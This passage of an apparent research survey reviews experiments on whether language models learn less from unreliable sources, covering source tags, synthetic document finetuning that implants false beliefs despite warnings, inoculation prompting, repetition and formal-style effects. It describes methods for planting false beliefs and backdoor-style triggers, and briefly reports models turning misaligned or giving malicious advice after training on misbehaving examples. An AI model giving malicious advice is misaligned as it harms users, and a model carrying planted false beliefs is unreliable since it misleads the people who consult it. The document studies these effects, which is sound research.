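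Allen-Zhu and Li then diluted the data. Only one eighth of the tokens came from the biographies they were testing, which they call useful. The other seven eighths came from the biographies of 100 million other invented people, which they call junk. In some runs, they put a special token in front of every useful biography. The last column compares the capacity for useful facts with the 1 bit per parameter that models reached after 100 exposures without junk:

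| Other seven eighths of the data | Marker on useful biographies | Exposures per useful fact | Relative capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | no | 100 | 1 |
| 100 million people | no | 100 | about 1/20 |
| 100 million people | no | 300 | about 1/3 |
| 100 million people | no | 1,000 | about 3/4 |
| 100 million people | yes | 100 | about 1/2 |
| 100 million people | yes | 300 | 1 |
| 1,000 people, endlessly repeated | no | 100 | 1 |

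The token restored about half of the capacity at 100 exposures and all of it at 300, although the model was given no explanation of what the token meant. Allen-Zhu and Li conclude that models can detect which domains are rich in high-quality knowledge and prioritize them. They recommend adding a domain name, such as wikipedia.org, to the start of each document. Other researchers have since tried this in real pretraining.

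But a source counts as "useful" here if its facts are repeated, whether or not they are accurate. The junk biographies are written in the same way as the useful ones, and nothing in the data contradicts them. The only difference is that a typical junk person appears at most once in a training run, so there is no benefit in remembering their birthday. The bottom row shows that repetition matters, since biographies of 1,000 people repeated over and over did no harm.

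On the web, repetition doesn't always indicate accuracy. A network of sites that copies the same false story a hundred times would count as useful in this sense, while a local newspaper that accurately reports thousands of events no one else mentions would count as junk. A marker on the copied story could help a model learn the false story.

The experiment also had no stage like Krasheninnikov and colleagues' Stage 2. It shows that a marker helps a model learn the repeated facts that come with it, but not that the model would then learn a new fact faster, from few exposures, because the marker had proved useful before. Krasheninnikov and colleagues also note that usefulness in Allen-Zhu and Li's experiment depends on how often a subject appears, whereas in their own it depends on consistency with other data.

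### From tags to web text

Krasheninnikov and colleagues list their use of toy datasets as a limitation and call for tests on the data used to train real language models. As of October 2026, no published study appears to have reproduced implicit meta-learning on natural pretraining text. *Implicit capabilities of language models* (2025), a Cambridge doctoral thesis, presents the effect again in its abstract, but on the same kind of alias data. The online primer *Out of context reasoning (OOCR) in LLMs* lists the effect among the things language models can do, citing only Krasheninnikov and colleagues.

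The effect may not carry over unchanged to real sources. In every experiment that varied reliability, one source was wrong as often as the other was right, for example 90% of the time. Real outlets mostly agree on ordinary facts. Two health websites might be right 98% and 90% of the time, and no one has shown that a gap of that size is enough to produce the effect. The tags in the experiments are also short, explicit and always in the same place, whereas a web page may show its source only through style and subject matter. The model would have to recognize the source from those cues and use that recognition in place of a tag.

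The effect could be stronger or weaker in full-scale pretraining. It grows with model size, and today's models are far larger than Pythia-2.8B. Models also see many more documents from each source in pretraining than they saw for each tag in Stage 1. But the effect shrinks with larger batches, and developers usually pretrain with larger batches than the 256 short examples used here. Those batches are also a much smaller share of the data, so it is hard to say what the results imply for pretraining.

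Researchers could test this directly. They could write pairs of articles about invented subjects, one in the format of an outlet with a good record and the other in that of an outlet with a poor record, and swap the claims between the outlets across runs. They could then continue pretraining a base model on the articles and ask it neutral questions. As with probes for reliability, they would need to match the outlets for style.

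## When models absorb claims from documents marked as false or unreliable

Several studies since 2025 have found that models mostly learn false claims even from documents that open with a statement that their contents are made up. If models learn less from text they have reason to distrust, they should have learned very little from these documents, because a pretrained model can already understand a warning in plain English. The tags in the earlier experiments, by contrast, meant nothing to a model until training linked them to reliable or unreliable text.

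### Synthetic document finetuning

Researchers usually run these tests with *synthetic document finetuning*, which means training a model further on many machine-written documents that assert a chosen claim. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, used this procedure:

1. They started from a description, several paragraphs long, of a world in which the claim is true, with supporting details and consequences.
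2. A language model proposed types of document (such as news articles, textbooks and academic papers), then ideas for each type, then wrote the documents and revised them.
3. They finetuned a chat model on 40,000 of these documents, about 20 million tokens in all, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

The loss is the same as in pretraining.

Slocum and colleagues used this method to implant 24 false claims, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B. Some were plausible, such as that Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025. Others were what they call egregious, such as that gravity follows an inverse cube law. The models generally acted on what they had learned, except for the egregious claims. The tests for the claim that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F included writing code for a smart oven. The models also stuck to most of the claims when a prompt told them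 that someone had just finetuned them on something false and that they should answer from common sense.

The training also changed the models' activations. Linear probes trained on ordinary true and false statements classified most of the implanted claims as true and the facts they replaced as false. Sturgeon and colleagues found a much shallower change when they finetuned a model to play a historical character. A stricter kind of probe could still separate all but the most plausible implanted claims from real knowledge, but it may have relied on quirks of the synthetic documents, such as how often they describe things as surprising.

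### Adding warnings

In *Negation Neglect*, Mayne, McKinney and colleagues (2026) used the same kind of training to test whether warnings prevent a model from learning a claim. They made up six claims, including that the singer Ed Sheeran won the 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics and that Queen Elizabeth II wrote a graduate-level Python textbook. They generated documents that presented each claim as true, then added several sentences at the beginning and end of each document stating that the content was false and that readers should not believe it.

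The *belief rate* is the share of test answers that treat the claim as true. Mayne and colleagues measured it with 50 questions per claim, some of them designed to catch a model that was only parroting its training documents. They trained a separate copy of Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, a large open-weight model from Alibaba, on each claim. These are the averages over the six claims:

| What the model was given | Belief rate |
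|---|---|
| Nothing about the claim | 2.5% |
| Finetuning on documents without warnings | 92.4% |
| Finetuning on the same documents with warnings | 88.6% |
| Documents with warnings in the prompt, no finetuning | 15.3% |

The warnings made almost no difference to what the model learned. Belief was similarly high when Mayne and colleagues also put a reminder immediately before and after every sentence that mentioned the claim. They found the same result in every model they tested, including OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5.

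The model can use the warnings when it reads the documents, since it mostly rejects the claim when they are in its prompt (bottom row). Similarly, when Slocum and colleagues asked models whether documents with disclaimers were trustworthy, the models easily found the disclaimer and identified the documents as false. But training on the documents still changes the model's answers as if the warnings weren't there.

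Models can also learn behaviour they are warned against. Mayne and colleagues took conversations in which an assistant misbehaves and preceded each with a warning that a model should not respond this way. Qwen3-30B-A3B, a smaller model, became misaligned about as often as it did without the warnings, but this was not true of every model. *Learning from Negative Examples* (2025) also reports that labelling content "DO NOT USE" fails to stop a model from learning it.

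### Fiction, low probability and corrections

Mayne and colleagues tested four other kinds of label with a smaller Qwen model. One presented the claim as fiction, and another gave it a 3% probability of being true. The model's belief rate rose from 12.0% before training to above 97% afterwards in every condition.

Here, labelling a story as fiction did not make models store it separately from facts about the world. This result counts especially against the idea that models sort what they learn by where it came from. Pretraining data is full of novels, and models seldom mistake their plots for history, so one might expect them to have learned this separation.

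Two changes to the documents reduced belief in the false claims. When Mayne and colleagues added explicit corrections, such as that Noah Lyles had actually won the 100 metres, the belief rate fell to 39.9%, though the more plausible claims still had the highest rates. When they wrote new documents that put the denial in the same sentence as the claim ("Ed Sheeran did not win the 100m gold"), the belief rate was 0% for one claim and 7% for another.

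The 7% belief rate was for documents saying that Brennan Holloway, an invented man, is not a dentist. The model denied that he was a dentist in open-ended answers, but still tended to write "dentist" in fill-in-the-blank questions. Training on "Brennan Holloway is not a dentist" thousands of times had apparently linked the name to the profession. When the researchers excluded the words about dentistry from the loss, so that the model no longer learned to predict them, the belief rate dropped to 1.6%.

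These results make sense if training mostly teaches the model which words follow which within a sentence. Training on "Ed Sheeran won" makes that claim more likely whatever the previous sentence was, while training on "Ed Sheeran did not win" makes the denial more likely. If the same is true of web text, an article that retells a hoax at length and then calls it false could teach a model the hoax, even though a careful reader wouldn't be misled.

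In informal finetuning tests prompted by the paper, plainly stating that the document was false did little to reduce the model's belief in its claim. Attributing the document to a known fiction author, or adding a credible expert's denial of about the same length, reduced belief significantly. This at first suggested that the source might matter, but the tests used only one claim, and the researcher who ran them later concluded that the difference was largely due to phrasing. Any mention of athletics or medals in the added text seemed to matter. The model may therefore have learned to disbelieve that particular claim rather than to discount documents by novelists.

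### Famous, invented and missing institutions

Slocum and colleagues tested credibility more directly by having a language model rewrite their finished documents in three ways. The first version replaced every invented person and institution with a well-known, credible one, the second used believable invented names, and the third removed all names and other signs of authority. The model being trained learned the claims equally well from all three.

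A fourth version replaced technical language with lay language, which did lower belief on some tests. The drop was largest on a test where the model compares two long descriptions of the world, one true and one false, both in technical language. The lay documents may have done worse there because their wording was further from the test's. The rewriting also made many of them more generic, so Slocum and colleagues couldn't tell which change was responsible. Belief depended much more on whether the documents agreed with the description of the false world and stated the claim directly.

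This is good evidence that a famous name adds little, but models may still learn to weight claims by their source. None of the versions attributed the claims to a source with a bad reputation, such as a tabloid or a conspiracy site, so the experiment could have detected whether models learn more from credible sources but not whether they learn less from disreputable ones. The documents also agreed with each other, so the experiment didn't test which claim a model would learn if a university and an anonymous blog disagreed.

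The number of documents may also have hidden a difference. In a separate test, belief in the more plausible claims was already high after 10,000 documents. If the model learned a quarter as much from each document with no names as from each one with famous names, 40,000 documents with no names would have the effect of 10,000 with famous names, and both models would show high belief on simple questions. But belief in egregious claims kept growing up to 40,000 documents, so a difference that large should have been visible for those claims.

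Slocum and colleagues also tried disclaimers. One stated that the document was synthetic and designed to make language models believe something false. A longer one identified the false parts, and another announced a fake document from "Makebelievistan". These reduced belief in the egregious claims but had little or no effect on belief in the other claims. Mayne and colleagues found high belief even in claims as absurd as the one about Ed Sheeran. They generated documents differently, which they think made the training more effective, and they used different models and questions.

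The plausibility of a claim mattered far more than its apparent source. Slocum and colleagues measured plausibility as the probability that the original model gave to the false option in multiple-choice questions about each claim. On most of their tests, this probability accounted for nearly 60% of the variation in how well the model absorbed different claims (an r² of nearly 0.6). What a model has already learned therefore affects how readily it absorbs a new claim, but apparently not because the model judges the document containing it. The original Llama model rated most of the synthetic documents as obviously artificial and learned from them anyway. After training, it rated documents about the implanted claim as more realistic than before, and for some of the plausible claims as more realistic than ordinary web pages.

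### A framing that prevented belief

One framing Slocum and colleagues tried did prevent the false beliefs. They trained the model on conversations instead of documents, and began each conversation by describing the false world, stating that it was false, and instructing the model to pretend it was true. When they removed this instruction and asked ordinary questions, the model no longer held the false beliefs. Putting a similar instruction at the top of documents prevented belief in egregious claims but only partly reduced belief in others.

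They suggest that the instruction gives the model a role to play, and that training then changes the role without changing what the model asserts outside it. Marks and colleagues give a similar account, in which the effect of a training example depends on what it implies about the writer. For example, an assistant that repeats a falsehood because someone told it to pretend is probably still honest.

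A simpler explanation is that the instruction contained a full description of the false world, so the model could predict the rest of the conversation from it with little need to store the claim in its parameters. Mayne and colleagues ran a short experiment, left out of their paper, that gives this some support. They put a paragraph describing the claim in the user's message, excluded that paragraph from the loss, and trained the model to reply with an entire document. The model didn't come to believe the claim at all, and they don't mention telling it to pretend. Supplying the claim in advance may therefore be enough to keep a model from absorbing it.

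A related method, *inoculation prompting*, works reasonably well for behaviour. As Anthropic describes it, developers change the training prompts to explicitly request an undesired behaviour, then use ordinary prompts after training. The model picks up less of the behaviour than it otherwise would. *We should study the analogy between inoculation prompting*, a post comparing the method with warnings on false documents, calls it puzzling that inoculation prompting usually works while the warnings usually fail, since both add text that should change how the model interprets the example.

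One possible answer is that the two tests measure different things. Researchers often judge inoculation prompting by whether bad behaviour spreads beyond the training examples, as when training on insecure code leads a model to give malicious advice. Mayne and colleagues test whether the model has learned the claim it was trained on. A warning might limit how far the effects of training spread without stopping the model from learning the claim. In their own experiment on behaviour, the effect was strongest on questions close to the training examples, as we would expect if this answer is right.

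### Why training overrides the warnings

Mayne and colleagues tested whether the model believes the claim because it can't predict the documents well otherwise. They trained a model in two phases on documents about the claim that Mount Vesuvius erupted in 2015. In the first phase, they combined the documents with answers to 150 questions about the claim. The answers came from the original model, so they never supported the claim. In the second, they continued training on the documents alone.

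In the first phase, the model learned to predict the documents while still denying the claim in conversation. Its loss on new documents of the same kind fell from 2.00 to 1.12. A model trained without the extra questions also reached 1.12, so denying the claim did not make the first model's predictions worse. But in the second phase, the belief rate rose quickly, even though the model could already predict the documents without believing them.

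They conclude that models have an *inductive bias* towards treating the claim as true, meaning that training tends to settle on this solution even when others fit the data equally well. They don't know where the bias comes from, and they call the explanation partial.

*We should study the analogy between inoculation prompting* describes the problem as a failure to learn a conditional behavior. Ideally, the model would learn to assert the claim only after a warning, as part of a document it knows to be false. But the documents never show what to write without a warning, so nothing in them discourages the model from asserting the claim everywhere. When researchers train a model to behave differently after a secret trigger phrase (a *backdoor*), they usually include examples both with and without the trigger. The 150 questions served a similar purpose, and the model's belief in the claim returned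 once they were removed.

### Why random tags worked when plain warnings did not

Mayne and colleagues acknowledge the proposal that models learn during pretraining to tell reliable sources from unreliable ones, and cite both Joshi and colleagues and Krasheninnikov and colleagues. They argue that if such a mechanism exists, it either doesn't generalize broadly or is weaker than one might expect. Yet Krasheninnikov and colleagues changed what a model learned with nothing more than a random string, and Berglund and colleagues did so with the names of two invented news outlets. The experiments differ in several ways:

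| | Tags and outlets | Written warnings |
|---|---|---|
| Marked claims per training run | about 2,000 people, or 60 chatbots | usually one |
| Other training text shows which marked claims are right | yes | no |
| Text per claim | a short statement from each source | up to 40,000 documents |
| Test | which source the model follows more | whether the model accepts the claim |

The model most likely distinguished between the tags because the finetuning data showed which ones marked reliable claims, since it treated them alike when the data didn't show this. A warning has a meaning in English, but the finetuning data gives no evidence of whether the warning is accurate, because nothing else there bears on whether the claim is true. Mayne and colleagues suspect that models also saw too few documents with such warnings in pretraining to learn how to update on them.

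If this is right, a model should learn to heed warnings after training on many claims with warnings, together with other text that treats those claims as false. Mayne and colleagues tested this on a small scale, with mixed or negative results. The evidence is somewhat better that models can learn to believe claims that carry a particular marker. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026), finetuning taught models to accept false facts placed inside a tag, and the belief rate kept rising with the number of facts in training. So it is plausible that models must see a marker used with many different claims before they learn to follow it, but nobody has shown that this is enough to make written warnings work.

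A related possibility is that the training loss rewarded models for using the tags but not for heeding the warnings. Using the tags improved prediction in Krasheninnikov and colleagues' first stage, whereas the Vesuvius experiment shows that rejecting the claim doesn't help a model predict the documents. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the tags still had an effect in the second stage, when using them no longer improved prediction. The reward may matter only while the model is learning what a marker means.

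The two kinds of experiment also use very different standards. The tag experiments found a small effect by comparing two groups of definitions, whereas a warning counts as a failure if the model believes the claim after thousands of documents. Slocum and colleagues found that models typically come to believe a claim after 2,000 to 10,000 documents. If a warning halved what a model learned from each document, this would take 4,000 to 20,000 documents, and the model would still be convinced after 40,000. The results for warnings are therefore compatible with models learning modestly less from unreliable text, but they rule out a reduction large enough to protect a model from a false claim that it sees thousands of times.

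A modest discount on unreliable sources would matter more when sources disagree, as Berglund and colleagues' outlets always did. Nothing in the finetuning data contradicted the documents about Ed Sheeran. In an informal test, Mayne and colleagues mixed documents that asserted a claim with an equal number that denied it in the same sentence that stated it. Belief in the more outlandish claims fell to nearly zero. The model's existing knowledge may have been the deciding factor, since the test didn't distinguish reliable sources from unreliable ones.

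Pretraining is closer to this mixture than to finetuning on a single claim. On the web, hoaxes appear alongside accurate reports of the same events, and popular novels appear alongside reviews that describe them as novels. This may be why models identify Harry Potter as fictional despite ignoring the label "fiction" in these experiments. A model could therefore also answer correctly about a hoax because accurate reports outnumber it, without having learned anything about the site that published the hoax.

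Retracted scientific papers offer a natural test, because journals often leave the text in place and add a retraction notice. In rough early experiments, Mayne and colleagues found cases where a model repeated a retracted paper's findings when asked about its subject, but identified the paper as retracted when asked about the paper itself. This would be expected if warnings fail in pretraining too. But the training data may also have included copies from before the retraction and news reports about the findings, and the researchers concluded that they couldn't separate these influences.

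## Other explanations: repetition, consistent errors and formal style

A model can favour true answers without distinguishing reliable sources from unreliable ones. True claims may appear more often than false ones. They may also have an advantage because everyone who gets a fact right says the same thing, while people who get it wrong make different mistakes. And if accurate text tends to be better written, a model that learns more from well-written text will appear to favour accurate sources.

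### Repetition

Joshi and colleagues describe a classic view in which a model repeats whichever statement is most frequent. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) found that how often a fact appears in the pretraining data strongly predicts whether the model can recall it, and that this relationship emerges early in training. But this is a correlation, and common facts differ from rare ones in other ways, perhaps including the reliability of the sources that state them.

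*When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) also found an effect of repetition in controlled experiments. Researchers trained copies of the same model on facts about two competing candidates, changing only how often each one appeared. In all nine combinations of model and random seed, more exposure to a candidate moved the model's preference towards it. The effect varied about tenfold, from a mean slope of 0.05 for a Llama model to 0.53 for a Ministral model.

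The clearest numbers come from Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*. He trained small transformers from scratch on mathematics problems with worked solutions. Some solutions were correct, and the rest followed a systematic false rule, such as expanding a(b + c) as ab + c. Each problem has only one answer under the false rule, so the comparison is simple. He counted how often a model with 3.5 million parameters found the false solution more probable than the correct one:

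| Share of solutions that follow the false rule | Problems on which the model preferred the false solution |
|---|---|
| 50% | 52.8% |
| 60% | 72.2% |
| 70% | 85.3% |
| 80% | 90.4% |

When the correct and false rules appeared equally often, the model had almost no preference between them, so being correct gave a rule no advantage. The false rule had a small lead, which Krestnikov attributes to its slightly shorter solutions. A model with 86 million parameters divided its probability almost exactly evenly between the two rules.

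Pretrained models are also less certain when two conflicting claims are equally common. In *Where Knowledge Collides*, Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026) trained models on invented biographies, including 1,000 pairs that gave the same person different universities or employers. One copy of GPT-2 XL was trained on only one biography from each pair, and its predictions became steadily more certain from layer to layer. Another copy was trained on both. Its certainty rose in the same way until layer 40 of 48, then fell as competing answers gained probability.

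Repeating a claim more often doesn't always make a model much more likely to believe it. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, researchers finetuned a model on 40 false facts. The belief rate was 8% with one document per fact, 28% with 100, and 32% with 500. Another hundred copies of an already common claim may therefore have little effect.

If models judge sources, they should sometimes favour one of two equally common claims. In Berglund and colleagues' experiment with two news outlets, the competing claims were equally common, so repetition of those claims can't explain why GPT-3 tended to follow the outlet with the better record. A harder test would give that outlet fewer documents than its rival and measure how many extra repetitions of the rival's claims it takes to outweigh the better record.

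### Scattered errors

The true answer can be the most common one even when most sources are wrong. Suppose 40% of documents give the correct date of a battle and the other 60% divide evenly among ten wrong dates, so that each wrong date appears in 6% of documents. A model that matches these frequencies and outputs its most probable answer will give the correct date.

This is still an effect of frequency. Krestnikov mainly asks whether models give the correct answer more probability than its frequency warrants. His paper is a single-author preprint, and in the current version he withdraws several claims he made in the first.

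His main corpus contains 5,000 problems in arithmetic, factoring, equation solving and differentiation. Each problem appears twice, once solved correctly and once wrongly. In one version, the errors are random. For example, a step that should read 6x + 15 − 4x = 2x + 15 might end in 2x + 11. In the other version, all the wrong solutions to a given type of problem follow the same false rule.

Researchers usually test such a model by checking whether it gives the correct solution a higher probability than one wrong solution. When errors can take many forms, this test overstates how strongly the model favors correct solutions. The test problems have 12 possible random errors on average. Suppose a model has learned that half of all solutions are wrong but can't predict which error will appear. It gives the correct solution a probability of 50% and each wrong one about 4%. The correct solution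 then wins every comparison because it is about twelve times as probable as any single wrong one, even though the wrong solutions together also have a probability of 50%.

Krestnikov corrects for this by adding up the probabilities of all the wrong solutions that his error generator can produce:

share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + sum over wrong solutions of P(wrong solution))

A model that only matches frequencies gets a share of exactly 50%, however many forms the errors take. These are his results, averaged over four training runs:

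| Parameters | Random errors, comparisons won | Random errors, corrected share | One false rule, corrected share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 71.7% | 18.6% | 43.5% |
| 12 million | 84.1% | 31.6% | 45.8% |
| 26 million | 89.2% | 44.1% | 46.4% |
| 86 million | 87.4% | 59.0% | 48.8% |

When the errors were random, the largest of these models assigned 59.0% of the probability to the correct solution, nine percentage points more than its frequency would predict. The usual comparison would have suggested a much stronger preference. The result was almost the same, 59.4%, on a second corpus made with a different generator.

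The low shares for the smaller models don't show a preference for wrong solutions. On a related set of problems, a 3.5-million-parameter model trained without any errors still gave about a third of its probability to wrong solutions it had never seen. It hadn't learned to concentrate its probability on the correct one.

The models showed no preference for the truth over a consistent false rule at any size. The correct solution's share falls slightly below 50%, mainly because the false solutions are shorter. Among solutions of equal length, it ranges from 46.7% to 49.3%. Krestnikov found the same contrast in models with 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters, where the correct solution's share was 54.5–56.8% against random errors and 49.3–50.7% against the false rule. Models also showed no preference for the truth over consistent errors in ordinary prose. When he replaced names throughout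 half of a set of Wikipedia paragraphs, so that every "France" became "Japan", models preferred the original paragraph in only 46–49% of comparisons.

Correct solutions keep their advantage over random errors even when the errors outnumber them. With four wrong solutions for every correct one, the 86-million-parameter model gave the correct solution 36.1% of the probability, compared with the 20% expected from its frequency. The effect on what a model writes can be even larger, because a model usually outputs only its most probable answer. On new problems, models of this size were right 52.8% of the time after training with random errors and 35.5% after training with the false rule.

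Models usually don't favour correct solutions over consistent errors, but Krestnikov hasn't established exactly which consistent errors this applies to. In one experiment, a digit visible in the problem determined which of many errors appeared, and the correct solution's share fell to between 43% and 45%. The correct solution was still more probable than the wrong one the digit selected, so the model may have been less sure of the correct solution rather than favouring the false system. In another experiment, a single false rule changed only the first multiplication and left the remaining steps correct. The 86-million-parameter model gave the correct solution a 55.6% share, which Krestnikov can't explain.

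Real falsehoods may also conflict with other things a model has learned. When he added steps that tied the false solutions to checks in other areas of mathematics, the correct solution won 60–71% of comparisons, depending on model size. He didn't measure the corrected share for this condition, so the result is only suggestive.

None of these texts names a source, so the nine-point advantage shows that a model can learn to favour correct answers without judging who wrote them. On the web, this would protect a model from careless sites, whose errors all differ, but not from a network of sites that repeat the same false story. The explanation also fits the TruthfulQA results of Lin and colleagues, since many people repeat popular misconceptions in much the same form.

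Researchers could test for source judgement here by attaching an outlet's name to each solution and making one outlet follow the false rule consistently. If models judge sources, that outlet should lose influence on new types of problem once other text has shown that its answers are wrong, but it should lose none if models only filter out scattered errors. The arithmetic experiment behind the persona hypothesis doesn't distinguish between these explanations, because the network only had to predict each source's answers.

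### The compression explanation and its withdrawal

Krestnikov originally used compression to explain why models prefer correct answers. A model that predicts text well can also compress it, since probable text needs fewer bits to encode. A correct rule covers thousands of problems, and so does a consistent false rule. Random errors take more bits because the model has to store each one separately. If training favours whatever compresses best, models should prefer correct solutions to random errors but not to a consistent false rule. Their preference for correct solutions should strengthen as the false system becomes harder to compress.

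In the first version of the paper, his main evidence was an experiment in which he picked one of several false rules at random for each problem. A small model preferred the correct solution in 47% of comparisons with one false rule and in 79% with two. He took this increase as evidence that the extra information needed to specify the rule counted against the false solutions.

The corrected share was 47.9% with one rule and 47.8% with two, so the second rule did not lead the model to give the correct solution more probability. The model split the remaining probability between two wrong solutions, which made each one easier for the correct solution to outscore.

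Another test fails in the same way. He used a single false rule with a table of 1, 4, 16 or 64 constants, so that longer tables took more information to store. As the table grew, the correct solution's share at 86 million parameters rose from 55.6% to 71.8% when he compared it with only the one wrong solution in the corpus, but fell from 55.6% to 51.3% when he compared it with every wrong solution the table could produce.

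Despite the paper's title, Krestnikov no longer presents compression as a mechanism he has measured, only as the motivation for the work. He also withdraws the claims that the effect appears at every model size and that models actively prefer consistent errors to the truth. His remaining claim is that models have a modest preference for correct answers over errors they can't predict.

### Formal style and spelling

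A model might also learn more from text that looks careful. Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Formality is Favored* by inventing 1,000 people, each with a date and place of birth, a university, a subject and an employer. For each person, they gave a model five texts in one style with one set of details and five in another style with a conflicting set, so both sets were repeated equally often.

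They finetuned Llama 2 7B on all the texts, then compared the probabilities it gave to short statements such as "[name] was born at [place]". A score of 50% means that the model favoured neither style:

| Style A | Style B | Statements on which the model favoured A |
|---|---|---|
| Newspaper | Novel | 63.9% |
| Scientific report | Novel | 61.8% |
| Newspaper | Social media | 60.7% |
| Correct spelling | Poor spelling | 59.5% |
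| Scientific report | Social media | 59.1% |
| Newspaper | Scientific report | 50.3% |
| Social media | Novel | 50.2% |

The preference for formal text is consistent but mild. It also appeared in Pythia-6.9B, which favoured newspapers over social media on 77.3% of statements but correct spelling over poor spelling on only 53.3%. When tested on Chinese texts, two models trained mainly for Chinese favoured newspapers and correct spelling on between 57% and 60% of statements. Larger Pythia models had a stronger preference for newspapers.

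The averages hide large differences between types of fact. In the comparison of newspapers and novels, the score was 80.1% for birth dates and 55.0% for employers. To check whether the model just favoured text that resembled the test, Li and colleagues rewrote the test statements in the style of a novel. The average hardly moved, at 64.8%, and they conclude that the style of the test has no significant effect. But the score for birth dates fell to 57.0%, while the score for university subjects rose from 63.7% to 83.5%. Wording therefore affects the scores for individual types of fact, even though these effects largely cancel out in the average.

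Formal texts may also be easier to learn from. When Li and colleagues trained a separate model on each style, with no contradictions in the data, the models learned newspaper and scientific texts faster and more accurately. One of their novel-style texts begins "Once upon a time, specifically on October 22, 1803", which puts more words around the date than a newspaper would. A model could learn less from such a sentence without having learned that novels are unreliable.

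### Where the preference comes from

Li and colleagues propose that models learn which features tend to appear in text that agrees with the rest of the data, and learn more from text that has them. Newspapers, unlike many novels, mostly agree with other sources about the world.

They tested the idea with two sets of invented newspaper names, A and B. Each marked text began with "According to" and one of these names. For some people, the training data contained two conflicting texts, one from each set, along with unmarked texts that supported one of them. For the others, it contained only the two conflicting texts. They then checked which newspaper the model followed for this second group.

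The score was close to 50% when the unmarked texts supported both sets equally. When they supported A over B by nine to one, the model clearly favoured A on people it had no other evidence about. The effect also appeared when the only cue was the volume number of a single publication, with numbers below 1,000 marking one side and numbers above 1,000 marking the other.

This is source-weighted learning. Repetition and style can't explain it, because the claims about the second group were equally common and the styles matched. Together with Berglund and colleagues' result, it is good evidence that finetuning can teach a model to follow a source that has agreed with other text. But repetition still matters indirectly, because a newspaper gains influence by agreeing with most texts, whether or not they are right.

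Li and colleagues then applied the method to real styles. When unmarked texts in the training data supported newspapers and novels equally, the model lost its preference for newspapers. When they supported novels by nine to one, it came to prefer novels.

This shows that agreement with other text can change the preference, but not that it created the preference during pretraining. Finetuning could overwrite a preference that arose for some other reason, such as ease of learning. Balanced evidence also erased the preference completely, which is odd if the model had learned from billions of words that newspapers are more accurate. A small set of texts that favoured neither side should have left much of what it had learned intact. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they ran no causal experiment on pretraining and that their results may not apply to real-world data.

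As of October 2026, no later study appears to have repeated the comparison of styles. Pham and colleagues reused the method for generating biographies but wrote them all in Wikipedia's style. *Register Always Matters* (2025) trained separate models on different kinds of web text and found that the kind strongly affects benchmark scores. Opinion writing produced the fourth-best model, which surprised the researchers. So text doesn't need to be impersonal to teach a model a lot, though that study didn't test conflicting claims.

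### Crude credibility judgement or mere bias

Preferring careful writing could be a reasonable way to judge a source's reliability, since a writer who misspells "education" may also be careless with dates. The preference for newspapers, which a model could have learned from real differences in accuracy, is compatible with this. A preference for long tables of figures over jokes, or for anything else that happens to accompany accuracy, would be too. The preference alone therefore can't show whether a model has learned to tell reliable sources from unreliable ones.

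Testing whether style loses its influence when it stops indicating accuracy would settle the question. The reversal in favour of novels suggests that style can lose its influence, at least when a model sees plenty of evidence during finetuning. A better test would compare what a model learns about new subjects from a well-written outlet with a poor record and a badly spelled one with a good record. Researchers would also need to check that both outlets are equally easy to learn from when they don't disagree.

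Whatever its origin, the preference gives well-written falsehoods an advantage. When newspapers were compared with social media, the model favoured the newspaper version on about 61% of statements, though nothing in the experiment made that version true. If a polished site publishes a false claim and ordinary people correct it in casual posts, the same preference would favour the false claim. The advantage is small, so more frequent corrections might outweigh it, but nobody has measured how many it would take. Results from Slocum and colleagues' rewritten documents suggest that other signs of authority, such as famous names, may add little when no other text contradicts the claim.

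A claim can also sound true because of its content. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave models a prompt containing obviously true and obviously false claims, each labelled, then asked about common misconceptions and surprising truths, such as the fact that a day on Mercury lasts longer than a year there. A model that had only learned what sounds true would do badly. They ran this test on copies of the open model OLMo 3 saved throughout pretraining, and performance repeatedly rose and collapsed even though ordinary benchmark scores were stable. Averaging several neighbouring copies reduced such swings on a related test but didn't remove them.

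These swings make it risky to generalize from a single saved copy of a model. Wen and colleagues found similar instability when they finetuned saved copies and tested whether the resulting models could draw conclusions from facts spread across the training data. A preference for formal text, or for a source with a good record, might also appear and disappear during pretraining. Researchers could check this by repeating the experiments on several saved copies.

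## How false statements and false examples in a prompt lead to false answers

A model that can answer a question correctly will often answer it wrongly after reading false text. Reading a prompt doesn't change the model's parameters, so this is an example of source-conditional prediction, and the mixture formula predicts it. In the earlier example of the encyclopedia and the forum, the model gives the true answer a probability of 0.57 when the prompt gives no clue to the source. The forum is wrong 60% of the time and the encyclopedia only 2%, so one false statement in the prompt raises the odds that the source is the forum from 7:3 to 70:1. The probability of the true answer then falls to 0.41. Further false statements barely lower it, because the forum is right 40% of the time.

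### Three accounts

Inferring an unreliable source is only one of the ways in which false text could have this effect.

- **Unreliable author.** The model infers that whoever wrote the prompt is often wrong, and continues as that author would.
- **Task.** The model infers what the examples ask for and does it. If every positive review in the prompt has the label "negative", then "negative" is the answer the prompt asks for.
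- **Copying.** The model repeats answers or steps that appear near similar text, without inferring an author or a task.

These accounts make different predictions:

| What the prompt contains | Unreliable author | Task | Copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| False statements about another subject | accuracy falls | no change, unless the task looks like "answer wrongly" | no change |
| Examples with labels that are wrong by a fixed rule | errors of many kinds | errors that follow the rule | errors that repeat the labels of similar examples |
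| Examples with random labels | accuracy falls | little change | errors that repeat the labels of similar examples |
| A wrong answer to the same question, marked as wrong | little effect | little effect | errors that resemble that answer |

More than one of them could be true of the same model.

### Wrong examples in older models

Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023), in *Overthinking the Truth*, traced the effect of wrong examples through the layers of 11 models. All are old and small by today's standards. They include GPT-J (6 billion parameters), Llama 2 7B and GPT-NeoX (20 billion parameters).

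Halawi and colleagues used 14 text classification datasets, covering sentiment, hate speech, paraphrase, logical inference and topic. Each prompt contained up to 40 labelled examples, followed by a new text to classify. In one version, all the labels were correct. In another, they shifted the labels by a fixed rule, for example labelling every positive sentence "negative" and every negative one "positive".

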